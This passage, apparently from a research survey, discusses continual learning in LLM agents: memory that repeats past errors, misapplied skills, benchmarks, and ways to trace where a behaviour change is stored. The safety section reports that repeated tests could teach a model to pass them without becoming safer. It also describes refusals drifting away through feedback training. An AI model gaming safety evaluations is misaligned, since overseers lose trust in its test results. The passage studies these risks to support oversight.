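An agent that learns from past cases can also repeat past errors. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembles a retrieved case, the more the agent's output tends to resemble that case's output, which they call "experience-following". This helps when the old output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the system also saves the new output, the next search may find two bad examples.

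One test used EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini and retrieved four past cases for each question. With a fixed memory of 100 cases, it answered 16.89% of questions correctly. When it saved every new case, its memory grew to 2,411 cases, but its accuracy was only 13.04%. When it saved only answers that matched the known correct ones, it ended with 1,012 cases and answered 38.86% correctly.

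A driving agent showed the same pattern. Its success rate was 40.53% with a fixed memory, 32.48% when it saved everything and 50.94% with the strict filter. For an agent that detects attacks on computer networks, saving everything made almost no difference, so the damage depends on the task. To confirm that bad records were responsible, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases but replaced its own routes with the correct ones. This version performed better than the one that saved everything, and the gap grew over time.

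The strict filter represents a human reviewer who always knows the right answer. A cheaper filter, in which a language model judged each case, raised EHRAgent's accuracy to 31.35%, but the driving agent scored 37.03%, lower than with a fixed memory.

The researchers also propose deleting records that have a poor history. The system removes a record after more than *n* uses if the average score of the tasks that used it is at or below a threshold β:

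(1/*f*) × Σ Φ ≤ β

Here *f* is the number of uses and Φ is the score for each task. The deletion rule can catch plainly wrong records as well as those that look relevant but help the agent little. With the strict judge, it raised EHRAgent's accuracy to 42.65%. With the language model as judge, it reduced the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%, because the judge's mistakes can cause good records to be deleted too.

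Summaries and rules add a further difficulty, since the agent may follow a bad rule and its actions may then serve as evidence for a new one. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". In their system, the agent stores what it did and how each task turned out. When a task requires advice, the agent writes it anew from these records and discards it afterwards. For the refund agent, the courier's mistake would remain in the case record and could inform the next decision.

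In tests on simulated science tasks with the model Llama-4-Scout, this approach succeeded 30.6% of the time. An agent that stored only past attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, and one that stored both attempts and derived rules succeeded 7.2% of the time, slightly worse than an agent with no memory (9.4%). But with Gemma-4-31B on the same tasks, storing both did slightly better than this approach, at 56.3% against 54.1%. Wang and colleagues also found associations between old rules and newly written ones, which fit their explanation but do not prove that the old rules caused the new errors.

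### When a good skill reaches the wrong task

A correct skill can still do harm if the agent uses it for another kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an agent that repairs faulty programs. The programs belonged to nine families, each with its own kind of fault. After each batch, the agent proposed a revised skill of at most 360 characters, and the system ran tests to decide whether to accept it.

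In eight test sequences, the agent first learned a rule for faults at boundaries, such as the first or last item in a list. The rule raised the score on boundary tasks by 0.398, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agent applied the rule to every task, the score on tasks with missing values fell by 0.461, and scores on three other types of task also fell. The tests had not revealed this because the agent had not yet been given those types of task.

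The researchers then used the same accepted rules and repaired programs to calculate what would have happened if the agent had applied each rule only to boundary tasks. The average score across the whole sequence would have been 0.816, compared with 0.713 when the rules applied everywhere and 0.775 with no updates. Six of the eight updates did immediate harm when applied everywhere, and none did when applied only to their own family. Because everything else was the same, this comparison isolates the effect of where a skill applies.

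Cheng and colleagues also give a condition for when updating is worth the risk:

π × α × *G* > (1 − π) × β × *L*

In this formula, π is the share of proposed updates that help, *G* is their average gain and *L* is the average loss from the others. The test accepts a share α of the helpful updates and a share β of the harmful ones. For example, 40% of proposals might help by an average of 0.05, while the rest do harm by an average of 0.10. If the test accepts 90% of the helpful ones and 20% of the harmful ones, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.012, so updating helps on average. If the average loss doubles because the agent uses each skill more widely, the right side rises to 0.024 and the agent would do better not to update.

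In 27 further sequences, with the families in random order, the agent with separate skills for each family accepted 63 updates, none of which immediately lowered its score. It averaged 0.848, against 0.793 without updates and 0.785 with one skill for everything. A more lenient test for accepting updates produced a higher average, but 11 of the 287 updates it accepted immediately lowered the score. The benefit depends on the model. GPT-OSS-120B already scored 0.909 without updates, and neither separate nor shared skills made a clear difference.

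The main difficulty for a working system is recognising which kind of task it has. In these tests, every task came with a label for its family. The agent's final score was 0.862 with the right family's skill, 0.764 with the original general skill, and 0.686 when the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong family's skill. When a router had to work out the family instead, the average score over the sequences fell from 0.848 to 0.810. Of the 46 updates that the agent accepted with this router, 14 made it worse at some other kind of task.

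## Does improvement without a weight change count as learning, and when is it enough?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent with fixed weights can learn, even when its saved skills and records clearly improve its work. They disagree partly about what "learning" means and partly about how far such an agent can improve, which affects whether a builder needs to train the model at all.

### Four views of what learning is

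Transformer defines learning most narrowly, as what happens when a model updates its weights. By this definition, only version A of the refund example involves learning, because the shop fine-tuned the model. In versions B and C, the agent makes the same decision without having learned anything. The definition is easy to apply, since anyone with access to the weights can compare them before and after. But a shop told that its model "doesn't learn" might wrongly conclude that its agent can't pick up a bad habit.

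A broader definition counts any update that persists while the system is in use, whether to the weights, records, instructions, tools or the program that runs the model. All three versions learn under this definition. In version C, each new case stays in the database and influences later decisions. Text that a customer pastes into one chat doesn't count, because it has no effect after the conversation ends. Hou and colleagues similarly recast continual learning as "continual capability evolution", and ask when and how a capability changes and where the system holds it.

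The broad definition oddly implies that the agent has "learned" if a programmer edits one number in the shop's refund function. It also doesn't measure how well an agent learns, so its supporters assess that separately, for example by asking how much experience the agent needs and whether it keeps its earlier abilities.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* defines learning by its results, which it measures in three ways: whether a gain survives further experience (retention), whether the agent changes its behaviour when the world changes (adaptation), and whether the gain helps with other tasks (transfer). To isolate the effect of memory, it compares an agent that keeps its stored experience with an otherwise identical agent whose memory is reset:

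Δ*P* = *P*(memory kept) − *P*(memory reset)

Here *P* is performance on the same tasks. In the banking test by Tablan and colleagues, Δ*P* was 17.0 − 6.4 = 10.6 percentage points for the agent that received corrections. Nearly all of this gain came from repeated tasks, so it is evidence of retention more than of transfer.

By this standard, the shop's agent may have learned nothing useful in any version, because approving an ordinary request on day 45 breaks the shop's rule.

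In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen calls the division between learning in context and learning in weights artificial. Brains also have several learning systems, but these overlap in time, and connections between neurons can change over milliseconds or over a lifetime. On this view, versions A, B and C are slower and faster forms of the same process, which engineers have split into separate parts. He thinks current models are weakest at positive transfer, where learning one thing makes the next easier. A model can often learn a new task from its context, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge into other contexts.

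### How a context can act like a weight change

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that a context affects a model's calculation in the same way as a small, temporary change to its weights. This supports the idea that the boundary between improving with and without a weight change is less sharp than it looks.

A language model is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the earlier tokens and passes a list of numbers to a small network, which first multiplies the list by a table of weights *W*. Let *a* be the list for the current token when the model has no context, and let δ be the change that context makes to it. With the context, the block computes *W*(*a* + δ).

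Now suppose that the block receives only *a*. To get the same result, it would need a change in its weights, Δ*W*, such that

(*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *W*(*a* + δ)

Subtracting *Wa* from both sides leaves Δ*W a* = *W*δ. This is one solution:

Δ*W* = (*W*δ)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

*a*ᵀ is the list *a* written as a row, and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying *a*ᵀ by *a* gives ‖*a*‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves *W*δ, as required. The solution exists whenever *a* is not all zeros. Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It has rank one, so every row of the table is a multiple of the same row, as in a LoRA adapter of rank 1.

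For example, let *W* have a single row, (0.5, 1), and let *a* = (2, 1) and δ = (0, 1). The block computes 2 without the context and 3 with it. The formula gives Δ*W* = (0.4, 0.2), so the new weights are (0.9, 1.2). Without the context, these weights also give 0.9 × 2 + 1.2 × 1 = 3.

Real blocks have extra connections that require a second correction, a list of numbers added to the output. Dherin and colleagues also worked out this case and checked it on a ten-layer model they had trained on simple numerical problems. The model's internal results matched to about one part in a million whether it was given the context or had its weights altered instead. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the mathematics but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

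The result does not mean a model rewrites its weights as it reads. The computer never calculates Δ*W*, and the context's effect disappears when the context is removed. The equivalent weight change also differs from one token to the next. In the example, suppose the next token has *a* = (1, 2) and the context changes it by the same δ. The block should now compute 3.5, but the weights (0.9, 1.2) give 3.3.

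The equivalence also does not show that the model has learned anything useful, because it holds for any text, including nonsense, and even for an untrained network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues therefore separately compared giving a model numerical examples in its context with fine-tuning it on the same examples. Both methods reduced errors at a similar rate, and the weight changes from fine-tuning pointed in similar directions to the equivalent changes calculated from the context. This is better evidence that reading examples can resemble training on them, although only for simple numerical problems.

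They also tried to make the effect last by calculating, for a single block, one fixed weight change that came as close as possible to the right changes for up to 100 inputs. Using more inputs made it work better on new ones as well. Such a change would remain after the context was gone, but it would only approximate the context's effect.

### Can a frozen model learn a new field?

Some sceptics argue that no amount of context can replace weight changes when the material is truly new. They consider a program that starts with random weights and teaches itself a video game over millions of updates, each building on the last. Suppose a language model is trained to imitate this program, then frozen and asked to keep improving at the game. The frozen model would have to work out, from the record of play in its context, what millions of further updates would have done to the program's weights. But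 its fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take before producing the next token. It might be able to imitate a few updates, but not millions.

To illustrate this, the sceptics imagine a model trained only on text from before mathematicians invented linear algebra, with several linear algebra textbooks in its context. To understand a sentence about eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices, which depend on other ideas it had never met. A student could spend weeks on the early chapters until these ideas became familiar, but the model's weights wouldn't change as it read. The sceptics therefore predict that it couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books, though nobody has run this experiment.

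One reply is that the limit on sequential steps applies only to a single token. A model can write down a conclusion, read it back and start the next calculation from it, so over thousands of tokens it can take far more sequential steps than it has layers. With enough training, a model might learn to write explanations that suit the way it reads. Sceptics answer that these notes are no different from a textbook, and that if the model can't understand an idea in one pass through its layers, its own explanation won't help.

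Another reply is that most jobs don't require mastering a new branch of mathematics. An employee mainly needs to know the company's customers, rules and past mistakes, and a model could keep these in notes. Suppose a model has a context window of one million tokens, needs half of it for the current task and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each of ten tasks a day. The notes would fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer might have released a better model that could shorten them, and the system could also keep most of the detail in files outside the window. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects that scaling up current systems will be enough to produce results indistinguishable from human learning.

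The practical reply is plausible for recurring work, but the tests in the previous section show that models don't yet use notes reliably. The banking agent struggled to find and apply rules, most of which were probably easy to understand, so its failures don't settle the dispute about new concepts.

### Trained caches and fast weights

Some systems don't fall clearly on either side of the boundary. A model ordinarily produces a key-value cache by reading a text, but a method called Cartridges trains the cache instead. The frozen model generates practice conversations about a set of documents, and gradient descent adjusts the cache until the model's predictions resemble those it would make with the documents in its context. The system can then save the cache and load it whenever it needs those documents.

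A trained cache comes from the same kind of process that trains weights, and it can last for years. But this isn't learning under the narrow definition, because the model's weights stay the same. Changes to fast weights, the ones that test-time training updates, meet that definition but don't last. In-place TTT, for example, updates some of a model's weights for each input and then resets them, so nothing carries over to the next input.

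*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes JitRL, a system that adjusts a model's logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, without changing its weights or the text it reads. JitRL keeps a memory of past attempts, retrieves those relevant to the current situation and uses them to estimate how much better or worse each action is than usual. It then adjusts the logits based on these estimates. If a model choosing between "approve" and "decline" gives them equal logits, each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the logit for "decline" by 1 would increase its probability to about 0.73, but someone who read the whole context would find no reason for the increase.

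### Eight methods compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. The researchers gave the model new training material in each of a series of stages, and after every stage they tested it on the material from all the stages.

The paper summarises the scores with two measures. If *R*(*i*, *j*) is the score on task *j* after stage *i*, and *K* is the last stage, then

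backward transfer = average of [*R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*)]

forward transfer = average of [*R*(*k* − 1, *k*) − *R*(0, *k*)]

Backward transfer is negative if later training damages what the model learned earlier. For example, a finance score of 70 just after finance training and 40 at the end of all training would contribute −30. Forward transfer measures how much earlier stages help with a task the model hasn't trained on yet.

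Two methods change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE adds entries to a written playbook and removes others. Four methods train all the weights: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), self-distillation (SDFT), GRPO and SDPO. GRPO and SDPO both train on the model's own answers. GRPO compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, and SDPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The remaining two methods are Cartridges and In-place TTT.

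| Method | What it changes | Three new domains in a row | Changed facts, in a cleaned-up test | Share prices after yearly company reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | System prompt | Quick gain in finance, almost all lost after biology | No clear gain | Worse on later years |
| ACE | Written playbook | Similar, slightly more stable | No clear gain | Better on past years, failed on later ones |
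| SFT | All weights | Ended below its starting score on at least one task | No gain, no harm to other facts | Near chance |
| SDFT | All weights | Ended at or above its starting score on all three | No gain, no harm to other facts | Improved on later years |
| GRPO | All weights | Ended below its starting score on at least one task | Small gain by the end | Worse on past and later years |
| SDPO | All weights | Gained in finance and biology, not in tool use | Small gain by the end | Held up on later years |
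| Cartridges | Trained cache | Flat or falling | No clear gain | Most stable, at 55–58% |
| In-place TTT | Fast weights, reset after each input | Flat or falling | No clear gain | Slightly below chance |

The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but the score fell nearly back to its starting level after the biology stage. The weights had not changed, so this was like a shop overwriting a good refund prompt with one about deliveries. A system that saved the finance prompt and loaded it for finance questions could avoid much of this loss, if it recognised which questions were about finance.

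SDFT did best in this comparison, but the researchers had changed the method. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses the model with worked examples in its context as the teacher. The comparison instead used the model as it stood after the previous stage, which makes the method closer to Learning without Forgetting. The good result is therefore better evidence for staying close to the old model than for moving knowledge from context into weights.

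**Changed facts.** The next test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that had stayed the same. At first, the results suggested a sharp trade-off between picking up changes and retaining stable facts. GEPA picked up the most changes, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, while GRPO learned some changes without such a drop.

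An appendix weakens that conclusion. Many of the "changed facts" differed only in format or wording, and the scoring gave no credit for answers that were less than half right. After the researchers removed the doubtful cases and gave partial credit, SDFT and SDPO no longer harmed performance on stable facts. On changed facts, only GRPO and SDPO beat the original model, scoring about 0.22 against its 0.17 in the last period. The trade-off may therefore come largely from how the researchers built the first test. The cleaned-up version gives some support to training on the model's own answers, but the gain is small.

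In the slow-change test, the model also had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. It trained on one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. The signal is very weak, and GRPO did badly, probably because a reward based on a nearly random outcome often reinforces the wrong answer. SDFT's accuracy on later years reached about 62%. Each year had only 50 test reports, so if this figure comes from a single year, SDFT made about 31 correct predictions, compared with about 25 expected from guessing.

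**An agent's own actions.** The models worked through chains of linked tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. The researchers tried only two methods, each on a different model. With an ACE playbook, a model with 32 billion weights completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Qwen3-8B went from completing none of these chains to 40.0% after SFT on a stronger agent's successful attempts, but it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. Text and weight updates both helped, but we can't tell which helped more because the models and training material differed.

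The paper concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. This conclusion applies to systems that rewrite a single prompt or playbook at each stage. None of the eight methods used a searchable store of records or a library of separate skills, so the comparison doesn't show how the systems in the previous section would have performed. It may also underestimate weight-based methods, which took only about 16 update steps per stage. The paper acknowledges that the methods might rank differently with larger models or models that reason at length before answering.

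### Using both kinds of learning

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a system should combine the two. They propose a core model, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory for facts and experiences. During use, the system saves new experiences in long-term memory and retrieves them when needed, so it can adapt immediately. Occasionally, when not in use, it replays those memories and trains the core model on what seems generally useful. It also compresses the long-term memory and discards some of it.

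They argue against relying on a frozen model because its memory must either keep growing or lose detail through compression, and the model itself can't adapt to a fundamental change in its work. They also warn that a trainable memory module, such as the one in Titans, may only move catastrophic forgetting to another part of the system. They are proposing a design and have not tested a complete system of this kind.

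Moving knowledge into weights also has drawbacks. According to *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the original form of SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It also depends heavily on the model's ability to learn from its context. This matters for the sceptics' thought experiment because a model that can't make sense of a textbook in its context will do a poor job of training its own weights on that textbook.

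### Store, persistence and transfer

A builder can describe a change precisely without settling what "learning" means, by saying which store holds the change, what it survives and which new tasks it helps with. A trained cache, for example, is a saved internal state that lasts until someone deletes it but works only with the model that produced it. A fast-weight update that the system resets after each input changes the weights for that input only.

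Transfer is the hardest of these to establish, because an agent can repeat a stored fact without being able to use it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that tests more than recall, including whether a system can combine a new fact with what it already knew, drop an outdated belief, and use a fact when a question only hints at it. If the shop extended its refund period to 60 days, a customer might ask on day 50 whether to keep the box. An agent that had only memorised the new number might not realise that a refund was still possible.

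For this change, a memory record or skill file should be enough. The rule is short, the model can already handle refunds, and the shop can edit the file when the rule changes again. A new product line with unfamiliar technical concepts is a harder case. The shop could first put the right documents in the context and ask the agent questions that the documents don't answer directly. If the agent does well, the shop still has to store the documents and find them when they're needed. If it fails even with those documents, better search won't help, and the shop will need a more capable model or further training.

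## How can one find out where a change in behaviour is stored?

In all three versions of the refund example, the customer on day 45 gets the same approval. To find its cause, the shop can change one part of the system at a time, keeping the rest the same, and see whether the approvals stop.

### Clear, remove and restore

The shop first writes a test request from a customer whose parcel reached the right address 45 days ago. It sends this request many times to a copy of the live system, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and a single answer proves little. If the agent usually approves, the shop resets one store at a time, starting with the cheapest:

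1. Clear the context. The shop sends the request in a new conversation. If the approvals stop, something in the old conversation caused them.
2. Remove the records. The shop detaches the skill files, tries again, puts them back and then detaches the case database. In version B the approvals stop without the refund file, and in version C they stop without the database.
3. Restore the old weights. The shop loads the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning and leaves the current files and records in place. In version A, only this step stops the approvals.

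The shop can restore older versions of its tools and system prompt in the same way. If no single reset reverses the change, the behaviour may be stored in more than one place, and the shop has to reset several places together.

Removing a record shows only that the approvals depend on it. The reverse test is to add the suspect record to the old system, which never approved late refunds. If it now approves them, the record is enough to cause the change.

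In a large database, the shop can find a bad record by repeated halving. It removes half of the records, checks whether the approvals stop, and continues with the half that causes them. Ten rounds are enough for about a thousand records if a single record is responsible. Sometimes no single record is responsible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which a model repeatedly condensed its memories. Its performance rose at first, then fell below that of an agent with no memory. The harm depended on how much the model had written, not on any one bad entry.

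A behaviour can also stop while its record survives. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes four checks, called gates: whether the record still exists (preservation), whether the system can find it (access), whether the agent uses it (utilisation), and whether using it changes the result (effect). If an employee rewords the description of the refund file, the program may no longer load the file. The approvals then stop, but the line about day 45 is still in the file and will work again as soon as something loads it.

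### When weights and memory change together

Often several stores change in the same period. Suppose that the shop retrains its model in a month when the agent is also filling its memory, and that success on a fixed set of tasks rises from 40% to 70%. To separate the two causes, the shop needs all four combinations of weights and memory. These figures are invented:

| | Empty memory | Full memory |
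|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40% | 60% |
| New weights | 55% | 70% |

The new weights add 15 points when the memory is empty (55 − 40) and 10 when it is full (70 − 60). The memory adds 20 points with the old weights and 15 with the new ones. The interaction is the amount by which the combined result differs from the sum of the separate effects:

70 − 55 − 60 + 40 = −5 points

The full system succeeds 70% of the time, less than the 40 + 15 + 20 = 75% that adding the two gains would give, because each improvement has fewer failures left to fix when the other is already in place. Retraining alone removes a quarter of the failures (from 60% to 45%), and memory alone removes a third (from 60% to 40%). If the two worked independently, the failure rate with both would be 60% × ¾ × ⅔ = 30%, which matches the table. The shortfall therefore doesn't mean that weights and memory interfere with each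 other.

A manager who knew only about the retraining would see that success rose from 40% to 70% and credit the retraining with all 30 points, two or three times its real effect. If she then deleted the memory to save money, success would fall to 55%. A before-and-after comparison can also miss large changes. If new weights lowered success by 20 points and new records raised it by 20, the success rate would stay the same.

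The comparison works only if both models read the same copy of the memory and neither writes to it during the test. Few published experiments fill in all four cells. For example, the eight-method comparison in the previous section tested updates to weights and to text separately, so it cannot measure an interaction between the two.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) carried out the removal test for memory on a larger scale in *Continual Learning Bench*. Their benchmark, CL-Bench, gives an agent a sequence of related problems and compares its results with those of the same system starting each problem afresh. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each of the six tasks.

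| Domain | Length of the sequence | What the agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, including those that are silent at the moment |
| Software repair | 19 bugs | The layout and conventions of two code repositories |
| Disease forecasting | 20 rounds of patient data | How patients' traits affect survival, across five differently organised studies |
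| Database queries | 40 questions | Table names, units and other oddities |
| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and price effects across three shops |

In the database task, an agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question. A correct answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a wrong answer scores 0. The database stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars, so an agent that remembers this can answer later questions with fewer queries. After question 20, the designers change the database, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

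The gain on a problem is the reward with accumulated state minus the reward without it, the same comparison as Δ*P* in the previous section. Because the tasks use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = [*r*(with) − *r*(without)] / [*r*(maximum) − *r*(without)]

If an agent scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, on a task with a maximum score of 1, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. Its normalised gain is therefore 25%.

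None of the tested systems changed its weights. The simplest kept the whole conversation history in context. Others kept a notepad that the model rewrote as it worked, maintained an ACE playbook, or used Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. Claude Code, a coding agent, shortens its history automatically. The table below gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals and the cost of one run through all six tasks.

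| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

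Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched full context on gain and cost when both used GPT-5.4. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad produced the largest gain of any system in sales forecasting but hurt performance in poker, where the model won 115 big blinds (the unit of stake) with its notes and 317 without them.

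In terms of the four gates, some agents preserved useful evidence but did not utilise it. In the fifteenth round of the disease task, an agent with a notepad had to estimate survival for 28 groups of patients whose defining traits were missing from the new data but had been covered in earlier studies. The agent decided that the groups belonged to some other study and submitted the same overall figures for all 28, which scored almost nothing.

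Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, so the intervals in their comparison leave out chance variation in the baseline. In poker, GPT-5.4 without memory won about 81 big blinds in the notepad system, 134 in the full-context system and 142 in ACE. Differences between the systems' prompts may explain part of this variation, but one run of each isn't enough to rule out chance. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) instead uses the average of five runs without memory as the baseline for every method tested on the same model and task.

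### Newer models and longer runs

More recent models don't automatically make better use of a long history. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) measured gains over matched runs without memory. With a single global history, the gain was 0.043 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.029 for Claude Opus 5, which did slightly worse than without a history. The paper's routing method raised these gains to 0.381 and 0.265, and replacing the router's choices with the correct ones added little. These scores can't be compared directly with those from CL-Bench, but they fit the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a skill can do harm when an agent applies it to the wrong kind of task.

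*SCLATE* (2026) tested agents over 30 simulated workdays. Agents scored higher with every form of memory than with none, but adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in memory lowered its score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

Another objection, from *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026), is that CL-Bench's sequences are too short to support a verdict on full context. As the history grows, each request has more text to process and costs more, so the paper measures both performance and cost late in a long run on one database. It does not retest Mem0 or ACE, so it challenges the case for full context on cost but does not show that another system would do better.

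### Other explanations for a change

A provider may replace the model during a memory test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that companies disclose little about how often they update their models. A tester can check for this by running a copy without memory throughout the test. In the banking test by Tablan and colleagues, the score of Claude Sonnet 5 without memory stayed level over four rounds, while that of the agent with corrections rose from 26 to 48 of the 97 tasks. A new model would probably have changed both scores.

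Someone may also have edited the system prompt or a tool. If the deadline in the shop's refund function were changed, for example, the change would survive a reset of the context, the records and the weights. Users can't tell the cause from the behaviour alone. xAI's Grok changed because its instructions were edited, while OpenAI's GPT-4o changed because of a training update.

A reset can leave old material within an agent's reach. In *SCLATE*, one model had no memory system but used an ordinary tool to recover rules from earlier sessions, so its "no memory" score partly reflected those rules. Before relying on a no-memory condition, a tester should check that the agent can't reach the old material.

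With 100 independent attempts in each cell of the two-by-two table, the 15-point effect of the new weights has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 7 points. The standard error of the interaction is nearly 10 points, so the shop could not distinguish an interaction of −5 points from zero. It would need about 1,500 attempts per cell to reduce that error to 2.5 points.

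An agent may also do better because it works for longer. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), Claude Opus 5's completion score rose from 42.2% in the first trial to 47.7% in the second, but the cost rose from $411 to $721. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 27.0% to 40.2% and used more than twice as many tokens. Extra work could account for some or all of these gains. It is a poor explanation for GPT-5.6 Terra's improvement from 27.8% to 33.2%, because token use rose by less than 4%. A fair control would give the agent without memory the same budget and fill its context with an equal amount of unrelated text, in case context length alone affects the score.

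Finally, the customers may have changed. A shadow run deals with this by sending the same live requests to the old and new versions at the same time. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a system in which only the active version can act and the software records where the two differ. This works well for comparing first replies, but in a longer conversation the customer responds to the active version, so the test can't show how the same customer would have responded to the other one.

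### What an outside user can test

A customer can do only part of this. She can repeat a question in a new chat, switch off memory if the product allows it, or ask a friend to try from another account. If the behaviour appears only in her account, a personal memory or setting is the likely cause. If it also appears in a new account with no history, the cause could be the weights, the shared system prompt or a tool, and she can't tell which.

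If the provider still offers two dated versions of a model through its API, a programmer can send both the same system prompt and questions, without tools or memory. A difference in their answers is good evidence that the weights changed, although the provider's software around the model may have changed too. If the behaviour appears in the chat product but not through the API, the product's instructions or tools are the more likely cause, but the product may also run a different version of the model.

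Anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public and repeat the whole test. If the model is closed, outsiders cannot restore old weights that the company has withdrawn. The best they can do is save a set of questions with the model's answers, ask the same questions regularly, and record when the answers change. This can show when the behaviour changed, but not where the change is stored.

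### What a safety test before release can cover

Developers and government institutes usually test a model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before release. These tests typically cover one cell of the two-by-two table, the original weights with an empty memory. Months after release, the system people use may be in any of the other three cells.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how the weights could drift in a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. The assistant refuses some requests about security flaws, and users object that they are professionals who need the answer for their work. Most of them are telling the truth, so training gradually teaches the model to give in when a user pushes back. The original test of its refusals then no longer describes its behaviour, even though nobody has attacked it.

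The Initiative confines its argument to weight changes because a company can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This difference is important for repair but matters less for evaluation, because a frozen model with a new skill file can also behave in ways that nobody tested.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in Subramani and Arike's series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, considers testing a model before release with an artificial memory of realistic size. This would make tests more expensive and might still miss the problem. In a real memory, one event leads to a lesson, the lesson changes the next decision, and that decision produces further records. Writing months of such connected history in advance is probably impractical.

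Another remedy is to retest the system at regular intervals after release. If Cursor's five-hour training cycles ran without a break, they would produce more than 30 checkpoints a week, and a full safety evaluation of each would take a lot of money and staff. When agents have personal memories, every customer's copy is a different system, so the company can test only a sample. Repeated tests may also enter the training data, so the model could learn to pass them without becoming safer.

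The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting drift by starting a new evaluation automatically once the system has moved a set distance from the version that passed. This would avoid many unnecessary tests, but someone has to choose how to measure that distance, and a small average change in answers could include a large change in the few that matter most. The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a system has learned, which investigators could use after an accident to work out whether the original training, later learning or both were responsible. It goes further in proposing continuous certification, which would let regulators see the system's behaviour in real time. Auditors would then need permanent access to the weights, training data and updates.

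In principle, a developer could inspect the parts of the network responsible for refusals after every update to check that they still work. This could reveal damage before it showed in the answers. However, current methods mostly describe a network whose weights are fixed, and researchers have no mature way to track these parts as the weights change.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* summarises 2026 proposals by Pacchiardi and colleagues to test how a system develops as well as its current state. Testers would put the system through many long sequences of simulated sessions, some hostile, and record how its behaviour changed. They would use these records to train a second model to predict how a given system will change as it gains experience. If the predictions became unreliable in live use, a "circuit breaker" would pause the learning or undo recent updates.

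Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that simulations may fail to predict a system's behaviour. Two nearly identical copies of an agent could come to behave very differently after slightly different conversations, which would make long-range prediction impossible. A system might also settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, only some of which appear in the simulations. Trial runs can reveal either problem but cannot rule it out, however many succeed.

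## What counts as forgetting in weights, context and stored records?

Suppose the shop's agent used to handle misdelivered parcels correctly and now gets them wrong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes four gates where the failure may lie. The agent may have lost the knowledge (preservation), fail to reach it (access), ignore it (utilisation) or use it without benefit (effect). The word "forgetting" covers all four, but each needs a different repair.

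### Forgetting in weights

When a model trains in stages, its forgetting on a task is its best earlier score minus its present score:

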